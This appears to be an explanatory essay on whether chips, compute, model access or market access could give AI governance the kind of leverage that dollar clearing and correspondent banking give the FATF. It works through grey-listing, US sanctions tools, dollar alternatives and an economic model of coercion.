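# Whether AI offers a chokepoint comparable to dollar clearing and correspondent banking

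## What does the FATF's power rest on, and what would AI need to match it?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. Its member governments founded it in 1989. It has a staff of 65 in Paris, by Lawfare's count, and no court or power to fine or arrest anyone, but governments rewrite their banking, company and criminal laws to satisfy it. The usual explanation is that banks need dollars and foreign partner banks, and those partners treat a bad mark from the FATF as a warning, so bankers in a country with a bad mark soon raise it with their government.

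International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have no comparable force behind them, and some people who want such rules have begun to cite the FATF as a model. The model's usefulness for AI depends on whether countries need some part of AI as badly as they need dollars, and whether someone can withhold that part.

### A body without binding powers

In the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), ministers wrote that the document "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members make a political commitment to put the FATF's standards, called the Recommendations, into their own law and to let outside experts examine the result. These examinations, called "mutual evaluations", cover both the text of a country's law and whether the country applies it. All members meet in a plenary at least three times a year and decide by consensus. The FATF (2024)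 counted Indonesia as its 40th member. Regional bodies apply the same standards to non-members, and the FATF (2026) puts the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions.

A country that does badly can end up on one of two public lists. The milder one names "jurisdictions under increased monitoring" and is commonly called the grey list. Governments on it have committed to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco in October and added none. That leaves 18 jurisdictions on the list.

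The black list is much shorter and contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) urges all jurisdictions to apply enhanced due diligence to any country on it, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures. The FATF currently calls for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

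The FATF attaches almost no consequences to its grey list. In the statement accompanying the *grey list* (2026), it does not call for enhanced due diligence, and it says that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers. It only encourages governments to consider the list when they analyse risk. If a grey-listed country's payments still become slower and more expensive, parties other than the FATF are responsible.

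The FATF's power rests partly on national regulators. After the October plenary, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that oversees American banks' defences against money laundering, told those banks to consider the FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The binding duty comes from US law. A US bank that acts as a correspondent, holding accounts and making payments for a foreign bank that has no direct access to the dollar payment system, must assess, among other things, how well the foreign bank's home country polices money laundering, as the National Law Review explains. A FATF listing bears directly on that assessment, though no statute requires the bank to close the account.

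In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argued that an international body's published ratings can change policy when the body is a credible assessor and the rated countries compete for capital. Banks and investors then restrict access to finance on their own initiative, which Morse calls "unofficial market enforcement". In a talk at UCLA about her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she said that listed countries face payment delays and higher charges. As foreign banks pull back, a listed country's own banks press for new laws and regulations, according to UCLA's notice for the book. This domestic pressure is important because it comes from a lobby with money at stake and a specific request.

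The FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024. The government agreed to an action plan, strengthened its supervision of banks, opened up information on who owns companies and increased its money-laundering prosecutions. The FATF ended the listing on 30 October 2026, after assessors visited to check its progress. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) points out that foreign banks could be expected to scrutinise Ivorian transactions more closely during the listing, with longer processing times and higher compliance costs. This doesn't prove that the banks' caution caused the reforms. Listing also doesn't always work this quickly. Haiti has been under an action plan since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed every deadline. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026)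 reported that in October the FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's pace.

Some scholars doubt that governments comply with the FATF because of pressure from banks. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported results that question this market mechanism and, by their account, confirm earlier findings. Their paper is a conference draft marked as work in progress, and they concede that most practitioners and scholars hold the opposite view, so it would be rash to reject the market account on this evidence. The dispute affects what an AI body would need. If governments comply for reasons that have little to do with banks, such as the embarrassment of a public failing grade, an AI body might make some progress with good inspectors and a list. If they comply because of the banks, an AI body would need a similar source of pressure,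 and there is no obvious equivalent.

### Hubs, and the states that control them

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that the shape of economic networks lets a few banks in a few countries hurt everyone else. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, since that is where the other users are, and over time a handful of nodes become hubs that most traffic has to cross.

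Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that one New York bank was building. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but governments could also use the system as a weapon.

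A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit or penalise others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state may have only the first power. In their account, the United States could oblige the big internet companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut other countries out of the network. It had both powers over financial messaging, provided its allies agreed, because SWIFT is based near Brussels.

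Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can put it to use. If several states share the hubs, they have to act together. This kind of power differs from market power, where a state with many consumers trades access to them for concessions, and from one country's simple dependence on another for some good. It also excludes commodities that many suppliers sell without common infrastructure. Their detailed evidence comes from SWIFT and the internet. They offer only anecdotes for dollar clearing (the settlement of dollar payments between banks) and global supply chains, so any extension to AI hardware needs its own evidence.

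The FATF does not control a hub. It judges countries, the United States and its allies have jurisdiction over the institutions that move dollars, and private banks decide whom to drop. Governments could create a similar assessor for AI by agreement, as they created the FATF in 1989, but they would have to take control of an existing hub, because hubs grow out of commercial decisions over decades.

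### From the chip factory to the customer

The place to look for an AI chokepoint is the supply chain, which begins with the machines that make chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced ones. Manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use lithography machines to make processors designed by other firms, most famously Nvidia. Buyers install thousands of these processors in data centres, along with memory, networking, power and cooling equipment.

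Data centres provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Some owners keep it for their own use, while cloud providers rent it out, often to customers outside the country where the machines are.

Developers train a model by using compute and data to adjust a set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A large model has many billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model, so controlling a model means controlling its weights.

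The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that receives customers' requests and returns the model's answers. This lets the developer close a customer's account at short notice. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone with enough compute can then run and modify the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have taken both routes. The chain ends with the businesses and people who use the models, and the governments that decide what companies may sell to those users.

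Several of these layers resemble hubs because a few firms in a few countries dominate them, but concentration alone doesn't give anyone lasting control. A bank needs its correspondent for every new dollar payment, while a chip keeps working after the seller can no longer track it.

### Denying a capability and compelling a policy

Much of the discussion of AI chokepoints concerns denial, which differs from what the FATF does. Suppose one state stops selling advanced chips to another. If the second state's AI systems are weaker or arrive two years later as a result, the policy has achieved its aim without the target having to agree to anything. The success of denial depends on how well the seller can police its exports and how fast the buyer can find substitutes.

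Getting a foreign government to change its laws is much harder than cutting off its access, though Farrell and Newman mention both among the things states do with networks. The target has to know what would satisfy the other side, and somebody has to be able to check whether it has complied. It must also believe that complying will restore its access, or it may as well put its effort into doing without. The grey list meets these requirements rather well, with a numbered action plan, an inspection visit and a way off the list. A chip embargo designed to keep a rival behind has no such exit, because lifting it would defeat its purpose.

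The two aims can also conflict, because a threat to withdraw access works only on a government that still has access to lose. Years of sanctions have pushed Iran and North Korea to the margins of the dollar system. Both remain on the black list, but further warnings to banks can reduce their access only slightly. A country already shut out of the chip market by sellers would be in much the same position, and would have a strong reason to build its own supply.

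An AI chokepoint comparable to the dollar would have to move a government to adopt and enforce AI rules even when it expects to lose industry, money or military advantage by doing so. Passing a law is easy, but a law against money laundering achieves little if nobody brings a case, which is why the FATF's action plans for Bolivia and Kenya call for more investigations and prosecutions. Similarly, a law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities would need inspectors to check that they do.

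Those who propose the FATF as a model for AI have so far said little about where the pressure to comply would come from. Shlomit Wagman, who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the FATF's risk group, argued in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), a commentary published by Fortune in May, that finance is a better analogy for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on existing global commercial infrastructure. She proposed shared norms, independent expert panels to assess companies and states, and consequences under which compliance would bring "trust, market access, and cooperation" and non-compliance would carry rising costs. She does not mention chips or compute, and apart from market access she names nothing that a defiant state would lose, whereas in finance such a state can lose access to dollars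 and correspondent banks.

Four things might play the role in AI that dollar clearing plays in finance. The first is the supply of advanced chips, where the United States and a few allies have jurisdiction over key producers. The second is rented computing capacity, which resembles a bank account more closely than chips do because the provider keeps the machines and can stop serving a customer. The third is access to frontier models through an API, which a provider can also cut off, one layer further down the chain. The fourth is access to large consumer markets. In Farrell and Newman's terms, conditions on entry to these markets are market power rather than a chokepoint, but they belong on the list because a company may change its conduct to keep its customers, and because market access is the only lever that Wagman names.

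## How does access to the dollar become pressure on a government?

Suppose a Kenyan importer owes a Thai exporter one million dollars. The importer's bank is in Nairobi, the exporter's is in Bangkok, and neither has a branch in the United States. The payment will still go through accounts at institutions in New York. The Nairobi bank can credit its own customers with dollars, but to pay another bank it must transfer dollars that the other bank will accept. For a sum this large, that usually means a balance at a bank in the United States.

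### One payment through New York

Each of the two banks therefore keeps a dollar account with a correspondent, the Nairobi bank with Bank A and the Bangkok bank with Bank B. Both correspondents operate in New York under US law, though either may be the local branch of a European or Asian bank.

The Nairobi bank takes the million dollars from the importer's account and sends Bank A a payment message over SWIFT. The message moves no money; it only tells Bank A what to do. Bank A checks the names in it against sanctions lists, deducts a million dollars from the Nairobi bank's account and pays Bank B. Bank B adds the sum to the Bangkok bank's account, and the Bangkok bank pays the exporter. Leaving out fees, the entries look like this:

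| Who keeps the books | Whose account | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi bank | Importer | −$1 million |
| Bank A, New York | Nairobi bank | −$1 million |
| Settlement system | Bank A | −$1 million |
| Settlement system | Bank B | +$1 million |
| Bank B, New York | Bangkok bank | +$1 million |
| Bangkok bank | Exporter | +$1 million |

The settlement system is either Fedwire or CHIPS. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire and settles each payment separately by moving money from the paying bank's account at the Federal Reserve to the receiving bank's. CHIPS, which belongs to a group of large banks, needs less cash because it offsets payments against each other. If Bank A owes Bank B $1 million and Bank B owes Bank A $900,000 on other business, CHIPS can settle both debts with $100,000. When both foreign banks use the same correspondent, that bank instead changes two entries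 in its own books, which are also in New York.

According to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026), CHIPS handled an average of $2.01 trillion a day in 2025, in about 632,000 payments. The daily average rose to $2.21 trillion in the first four months of 2026. Only 42 institutions take part directly, ten fewer than in 2011. On 28 November 2025, CHIPS settled a record $2.97 trillion, breaking the record set in June 2008 (The Clearing House, 2025). Fedwire moves more, over $4 trillion on an average day, though much of that is domestic business.

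The dollar accounted for only about half the value of payments sent over SWIFT in 2025, with the euro a clear second. Its share of foreign exchange is much larger. The Bank for International Settlements' survey for April 2025 found the dollar on one side of 89% of all trades. A dealer who wants to turn Kenyan shillings into Thai baht will normally sell the shillings for dollars and then buy baht, because few people trade the two currencies directly. The two banks may therefore still need dollars even if the invoice is in another currency.

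The payment comes under US jurisdiction when Bank A handles it. Bank A has to obey American sanctions whatever the nationality of its customers, and US law also punishes a foreign bank that causes an American one to break them. If the Nairobi bank deleted a sanctioned buyer's name from the message so that Bank A would let the payment through, the Nairobi bank would commit an offence under US law even though it acted outside the United States.

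Bank A can also drop the Nairobi bank as a customer and return its balance. The Nairobi bank keeps its shilling business and everything it has already received, but it can't make further dollar payments through that account. It may have a second correspondent that can handle them. If not, it can open an account with a bank in, say, London that has its own correspondent in New York, and pay an extra intermediary each time.

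Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, explain that such detours cost more and that the switch can interrupt payments in both directions. They cite central bankers' data for 2012 to 2015 showing that when a country lost 1% of its correspondents, the value of its cross-border payments typically fell by 1.3%. The causation may partly run the other way, since banks also close accounts where business is shrinking. If no bank will take on the Nairobi bank, its customers can no longer make or receive ordinary dollar payments, including payments for imports and money from relatives abroad.

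### From a listing to a law

Kenya is on the FATF's grey list, so Bank A has a reason to look harder at the Nairobi bank even if the Nairobi bank has done nothing wrong. The FATF asks very little of Bank A when a country is on the grey list. For Myanmar, which is on the black list, it asks for enhanced checks and has threatened to call for countermeasures if it sees no further progress by February 2027, according to the National Law Review. The countermeasures it already seeks against Iran and North Korea include a ban on new correspondent relationships and a review of existing ones, according to the Indonesian-language news page *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (HeadTopics, 2026). Like the US Treasury, Singapore's central bank issued its own notice after the October plenary, *October 2026 FATF Statement* (MAS, 2026).

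Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks deciding which customers are worth keeping. Collin and colleagues describe a bank as balancing the cost of checking a customer against the penalty it expects from its regulator. More checking lowers the expected penalty, but a listing raises it at every level of checking, so the bank checks more and some customers are no longer worth the expense.

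Even a small compliance bill can make a correspondent account unprofitable. A British bank cited by Collin and colleagues usually spent no more than £2,400 on maintaining an account, but enhanced checks added between £7,000 and £20,000, making it four to nine times as expensive. An account that earned the bank £5,000 would have been profitable without the extra checks and loss-making with them. The bank also risks fines for getting it wrong, such as the $1.1 billion that Standard Chartered had to pay for money-laundering and sanctions failures, an example Morse gave in her UCLA talk. On those terms, it doesn't take much suspicion for a bank to drop a small foreign customer. In a 2014 survey of 298 banks, also cited by Collin and colleagues, over 31% had ended relationships because of the rising cost of compliance.

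The same researchers tested whether this affects actual payments. SWIFT gave them monthly counts of payments between bank customers in every connected country from 2004 to mid-2014, and they compared the counts before and after the FATF listed a country. Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number of payments they sent did not change consistently.

This is the best direct evidence that grey-listing disrupts payments. If banks were acting out of fear of their regulators, though, payments from countries with strict regulators should have fallen most. Collin and colleagues instead found that the decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls. They also found limited evidence of any effect on trade. Grey-listing probably makes cross-border banking slightly slower and more expensive, which is much less severe than exclusion.

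Even so, Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that local banks pass enough of this pressure on to their government that it changes the law. In her UCLA talk, she said that a head of government may never have heard of the FATF until the banking association raises the alarm.

Morse tested the argument on laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. The FATF started its current listing process in February 2010, at the beginning of that rise. Since the timing alone proves little, she compared countries the FATF had listed with countries it had not.

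In 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed. Yet the estimated chance of having one within 60 months was almost 100% for a listed country and about 25% for an unlisted one. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, moved more slowly than several poorer countries that it did list.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't separate the banks' influence from other effects of listing. Listing also publicizes a government's defects and sets a deadline, and either might speed up legislation. Morse has two further kinds of evidence for pressure from banks. Countries for which cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, as one would expect if banks were responsible. She also traced the politics in individual countries.

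In the Philippines, the first grey-listing made little difference to lending by foreign banks. Lending then fell steeply as the listing continued and the FATF threatened harsher action. Remittances from Filipinos working abroad became more expensive to send, and the firms that handle them campaigned for reform. The president signed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012, and the FATF took the country off its list a year later. Zerden (2022) notes a similar mobilisation in Thailand in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of the book. Foreign lending to Turkey also fell, but the FATF was threatening to suspend Turkey's membership too, so we can't tell from this case which threat worked.

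The weakest part of the market account is Morse's statistical finding that international banks moved money out of listed countries, which she first reported in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. The estimate depends on which countries it includes. Many listed countries lack the economic data that her full model needs, and in a broader sample the effect becomes too small to distinguish from zero. Case Ruchala and Nance, who doubt the market account, fairly point out that banks have many other sources of information about a foreign customer, some much more detailed than a list of countries.

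Fear of an FATF listing might push a government to legislate even where the losses would be small. If the country's bankers tell the finance minister that a listing will be ruinous, the minister has good reason to act before anyone has measured the damage. The FATF's power would then depend on what governments believe about banks, and that belief would be credible because some banks have visibly been cut off.

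The FATF also benefits because nobody can easily negotiate with the banks. Zerden highlights Morse's observation that a listed government can't persuade the FATF to make the banks stop, because the FATF never told them to act. The arrangement spares the United States some of the political backlash from open coercion. The lists have included at least 18 official US allies, which makes them harder to dismiss as an American enemies list.

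The pressure gets laws passed faster than it changes what officials do. The FATF put the Philippines back on the grey list in 2021 and kept it there until February 2025. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Making bank transfers more expensive doesn't give governments the trained investigators and working courts that some of these countries lack.

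### Banks that go further than the rules

Because the enforcers are private firms protecting themselves, they often cut off more people than any government intended. In what bankers call de-risking, a bank closes the accounts of a whole category of customers because judging them one at a time costs too much. Money-transfer companies and charities working in poor countries often lose their accounts this way. Morse, who credits the banks with spreading good laws, also found in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (2020) that the banking rules large economies adopted after the 2008 financial crisis had unintentionally reduced the supply of trade finance in weaker economies. Exporters in those countries had no part in the conduct that the rules addressed.

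Over-compliance gives a government more leverage, because banks refuse even business that regulators could not have found, but it also makes the pressure hard to adjust and slow to remove. After the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, the United States and Europe lifted many of their sanctions, but large Western banks mostly stayed away. They had little to gain in Iran and remembered the fines. In her UCLA talk, Morse warned that Russia could face the same difficulty after a settlement over Ukraine, because governments can't order companies to return when they repeal sanctions.

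Grey-listed countries face a milder form of this pressure. After the FATF removed four countries in October 2026, the National Law Review advised American banks to reassess the risk instead of automatically relaxing their controls on every customer with a link to them. A government deciding whether to accept costly reforms has to consider that the reward may arrive late or only in part.

### When the United States acts directly

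The United States has stronger tools than the FATF's lists and can use them without the FATF's consent. These tools depend on the same accounts in New York, but the US government names the target and threatens anyone who continues to serve it.

Section 311 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, allows the Treasury to declare a foreign bank, or a whole country, a "primary money laundering concern". The most severe measure the Treasury can then take is to forbid American banks to keep correspondent accounts for the target.

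In September 2005 the Treasury proposed such a finding against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that it accused of handling illicit money for North Korea. Although the proposal did not yet bind anyone, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, foreign banks cut ties with the bank, and the Macau authorities took over its management and froze about $25 million belonging to North Korean customers. Banks elsewhere in Asia also began to avoid North Korean business.

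The Treasury's action hurt North Korea even though the country had almost no trade with the United States, but the political results were mixed. North Korea stayed away from the six-country talks on its nuclear programme for more than a year and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. When it agreed to a deal in February 2007, it insisted on getting the money back. Washington consented but had trouble returning the money, because commercial banks were by then too afraid of the funds to transfer them. In June 2007 the money finally went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a commercial bank in Russia's Far East. North Korea shut down its main reactor the following month.

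The case against BNP Paribas shows how the United States can punish a bank that is far too large to cut off. In 2014 the French bank pleaded guilty to moving dollars through New York for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions, partly by leaving their names out of payment messages. Collin and colleagues put the penalty at $8.9 billion, more than half of the $15 billion in money-laundering and sanctions fines that US regulators imposed that year. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars there for one year. President François Hollande complained to Barack Obama that the penalty was disproportionate, but the bank paid. The offence had a clear link to the United States because the payments had passed through correspondents in New York, as the Kenyan importer's did.

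Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the deal involved no dollars and no Americans. The threat is that they will lose their own access to the United States. When Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, he restored these penalties, many of which applied to foreign firms with no presence in America, as Farrell and Newman describe. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

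European governments made it unlawful for their companies to comply with the American measures, and in January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without dollars. The big European firms still left Iran rather than give up the American market, despite this joint effort by three of America's richest allies. INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders wound it up in 2023.

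On 22 December 2023 Joe Biden extended the method to Russia's war economy. His executive order threatened to cut foreign banks off from their US correspondent accounts, or freeze their American assets, if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat to cover dealings with a much longer list of sanctioned Russian people and organisations, including the country's largest banks.

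Banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf tightened their checks within weeks of the December order. Many delayed or returned payments from Russia, including some for ordinary civilian goods. Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier. By then, the Treasury had hardly needed to punish anyone. In January 2025 it did sanction Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan for helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions. Making an example of a small bank in a small country had few drawbacks for the Treasury.

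### Where the pressure fails

None of this compelled Russia to end the war. The FATF's most severe measures have not made Iran or North Korea comply either. HeadTopics reports that Iran has left most of its 2016 action plan unfinished. Iran has reported progress on ratifying two relevant UN conventions, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. The Tribune reports that the FATF still wants Iran to make terrorist financing a crime and to create a system for freezing the assets of designated people. A government that sees its armed allies abroad as part of its defence would find the first demand hard to accept, whatever the banks did.

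North Korea has even less access to banks left to lose, and it has learned to steal money held outside the banking system. The FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Russia's response is more instructive for other large countries because it had a lot of trade to protect. It moved most of its business with China out of dollars and euros, and Russian officials now say that roubles and yuan cover well over 90% of it. Small Chinese regional banks with little American business took on customers that the large banks had turned away. Reuters reported in April 2025 that major Russian banks had built a netting system, called the China Track, that offsets Russian importers' debts against exporters' earnings so that less money has to cross the border. Trade between the two countries reached a record of about $245 billion in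 2024, despite disruption that spring. The American threat had added commissions and delays but had not stopped the goods.

China has been building a more lasting alternative. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, opened in 2015 and does for the yuan roughly what CHIPS does for the dollar. China's central bank reported that CIPS processed about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, over 40% more than the year before. That is a little over $90 billion per working day, around a twentieth of the CHIPS average for the same year.

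CIPS lets a bank make payments without going through an American institution, provided that the recipient wants yuan. China restricts the movement of capital across its borders, so a foreign company has fewer places to invest yuan than dollars. The yuan still made up only about 3% of payments over SWIFT in 2025, although that figure excludes payments that CIPS carries without SWIFT messages. China's biggest banks also do a lot of business in dollars, which is why they backed away from Russian customers in 2024 even though they could have paid them in yuan. A second payment system protects a bank from being cut off from the first only if the bank can do without dollars.

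Dollar payments can also be settled outside the United States. Hong Kong, for example, has a system that settles them on the books of HSBC. It saves time during the Asian working day, but HSBC needs its American business too much to ignore a US sanctions order.

Dollar stablecoins come closer to removing the correspondent bank. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar, and the holder can send it to anyone with a suitable digital wallet. In the opening example, the Kenyan importer could buy a million tokens and send them to the Thai exporter in minutes, with no entry on the books of Bank A or Bank B. By late 2025 stablecoins were worth about $300 billion in total, nearly all of them tied to the dollar. CHIPS settles more than that in a morning, but each token can be spent many times, and sanctioned traders need to move far less money than CHIPS handles.

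The tokens still have two points of control. Most holders eventually want ordinary money, and the exchange that provides it needs a bank. The issuer can also freeze tokens in a particular wallet. In March 2025 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under US sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services. Its customers soon moved to a successor called Grinex, and some recovered their funds through a new rouble-backed token, which Tether cannot freeze. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex and the new token's issuer that August.

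A correspondent bank would have asked who these customers were before opening the account. Many countries still don't require their crypto exchanges to ask, or don't check that they do. At its October 2026 plenary, the FATF agreed to speed up enforcement of its standards in countries with large crypto markets. The Tribune reports that the FATF will start with a new targeted review of how those countries apply the standards.

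## What makes one chokepoint stronger than another?

A bank in Nairobi answers its New York correspondent's questions because losing the account would be worse. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger base a theory of international power on this kind of calculation. Their theory helps explain why threatening to cut off access to dollars can sway a government when threatening to cut off most other goods would not.

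### What a threat is worth

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2023), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, start from the fact that even a very powerful state has no legal authority over foreign firms and governments. It can only offer them a choice between doing what it asks and losing access to something it controls. Write V for what the target's business is worth with access, V₀ for what it is worth without, and C for the cost of doing what the controller asks. The target complies if

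V − C ≥ V₀

or, rearranged, if C is no larger than V − V₀. A bank that earns $5 million a year with a dollar account and would earn $1 million without one will accept demands that cost it up to $4 million a year. If the demands cost $6 million, it will give up the account, however much that hurts.

What a government would give up by complying therefore matters as much as what it would lose by being cut off. Most governments give up little by passing a law that makes banks check their customers, so a modest threat may be enough. A government would give up far more by accepting a rule that stopped it from building an AI system it wanted for its armed forces, and a threat that got the banking law passed might fall far short.

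Clayton and his co-authors also argue that a state gains power by combining threats. It can tell a foreign firm that it will lose access to both dollars and semiconductors if it commits a breach in one area, which is worse than losing either one alone. This makes an AI chokepoint harder to identify. If a country adopted AI rules because Washington had threatened its dollar accounts, the pressure would have come from finance, even though the rules concerned AI.

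### Six tests

The dollar's strengths suggest six tests for any other candidate.

Concentration of control is the share of the supply that one government, or a few governments willing to act together, can shut off. Control over dollar clearing is highly concentrated because nearly all of it runs through institutions subject to American law. If several governments share control, the target needs only one of them to keep supplying it.

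A chokepoint is stronger when the target has only poor substitutes for what it would lose. A government whose firms can switch suppliers cheaply has little reason to change its laws. INSTEX failed to keep European companies in Iran because it could not replace the American market.

Revocability is how quickly and completely the controller can withdraw access it has already granted. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* describes suppliers punishing a customer by refusing all its future orders, a threat that works only if the customer will need to order again. A bank with dollar business will need continued access, but a firm that has bought a machine outright can keep using it for years, and during that time the supplier can withhold only repairs and newer machines. This matters for policy because a government can pass a law to gain access and then stop enforcing it, and it has a reason to keep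 enforcing the law only if it can lose that access.

A controller also needs visibility of use, meaning it can see who is using the input and for what. A correspondent bank can see this in its payment messages, unless a customer hides the names, as BNP Paribas did. A controller that can't tell its targets from other users has to either let the targets through or cut off everyone. If it cuts off everyone, a government gains nothing by complying because it will suffer either way. Payment records don't show whether a foreign government applies its own law, so the FATF also needs its assessors.

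Private enforcement means that firms cut off risky customers on their own initiative, as banks do after an FATF listing, which leaves the target with nobody to bargain with. Firms can also be easier to push than their governments, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026). They imagine the United States trying to get a small European country to give up network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives in considers only its own cost of switching, but its departure makes the equipment less useful to the remaining firms, so the next one gives in more readily. The country's government would count the combined loss and hold out longer.

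Pressuring the government can still work better when the threat would hurt different firms from the ones whose conduct the controller wants to change, because the government can change the law for one industry to protect another. A state that wanted other countries to pass AI laws would often be in this position, since only a government can pass a law. The FATF's lists get around this problem because the banks they hurt lobby their own government. The Huawei model also assumes that the government does nothing while a foreign power pressures its firms, but in 2018 European governments made it unlawful for their companies to comply.

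The last test is how much the controlling government loses by carrying out its threat, including export sales, the goodwill of allies and customers who leave for good. A target will doubt a threat that would hurt the controller badly. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, assume that the controller loses nothing by expelling one small firm because the rest of the market doesn't notice. That assumption fits Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan but not a bank the size of BNP Paribas. The controller's own exporters may also resist. A bank that drops a small foreign client loses a few thousand pounds a year, while a manufacturer told to abandon a large foreign market has good reason to lobby against the order.

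### How much a cut-off costs

Concentration and substitutes determine how much a target loses, and Clayton and colleagues give a formula for combining them. Suppose a country buys payment services from several foreign suppliers, and a share s of this spending goes to suppliers under one controller's authority. The services differ somewhat, so if the country loses some suppliers, it is worse off even if it spends the same money with the rest.

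Economists describe how easily buyers switch with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one supplier raises its price by 1% relative to another's, buyers purchase about σ% less from it relative to the other. A high σ means that the suppliers are nearly interchangeable. Assume that σ is constant and greater than 1. When the controller withdraws its share, the cost of a given quantity of the combined service, or bundle, rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1)). The quantity of the bundle that the same money buys therefore falls by

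1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

With s = 0.9 and σ = 3, the exponent is one half. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, so the buyer gets 32% of what it had before, a fall of 68%. Two more cases show how share and substitutes trade off:

| Controlled share of spending (s) | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Cost of the bundle multiplies by | Fall in what the same money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.2 | 68% |
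| 90% | 6 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 60% | 3 | 1.6 | 37% |

Market share alone is a poor measure of leverage, because a controller with 90% of a market where buyers can easily switch has no more power than one with 60% of a market where switching is hard.

Time changes a chokepoint's strength mainly through σ. A week after losing its correspondent, a bank may have no good alternative. Within a year it may have found another bank to carry its payments at a higher price, and within ten years its government may have helped to build a separate system. If σ rises from 3 to 6, the fall shrinks from 68% to 37%, with the controller's share fixed at 90%. Clayton and colleagues use a single value of σ for each industry, meant for the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but a country hasn't had time to build a new financial system.

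These percentages also concern only one input. Losing 68% of imports of a minor input, such as printer ink, would not do enough harm to make a country change its laws. To calculate the loss to the whole economy, Clayton and colleagues weight each industry by its share of spending and by how much of that spending goes abroad. They also allow for buyers switching to domestic suppliers.

For financial services they use a σ of 1.78, against 6 for all other goods and services combined. At 1.78, losing suppliers with a 90% share multiplies the cost of the foreign bundle by about 19, while losing suppliers with an 80% share multiplies it by about 8. Because the drop is so steep, they warn that a small rival to Western finance could do disproportionate damage to American power.

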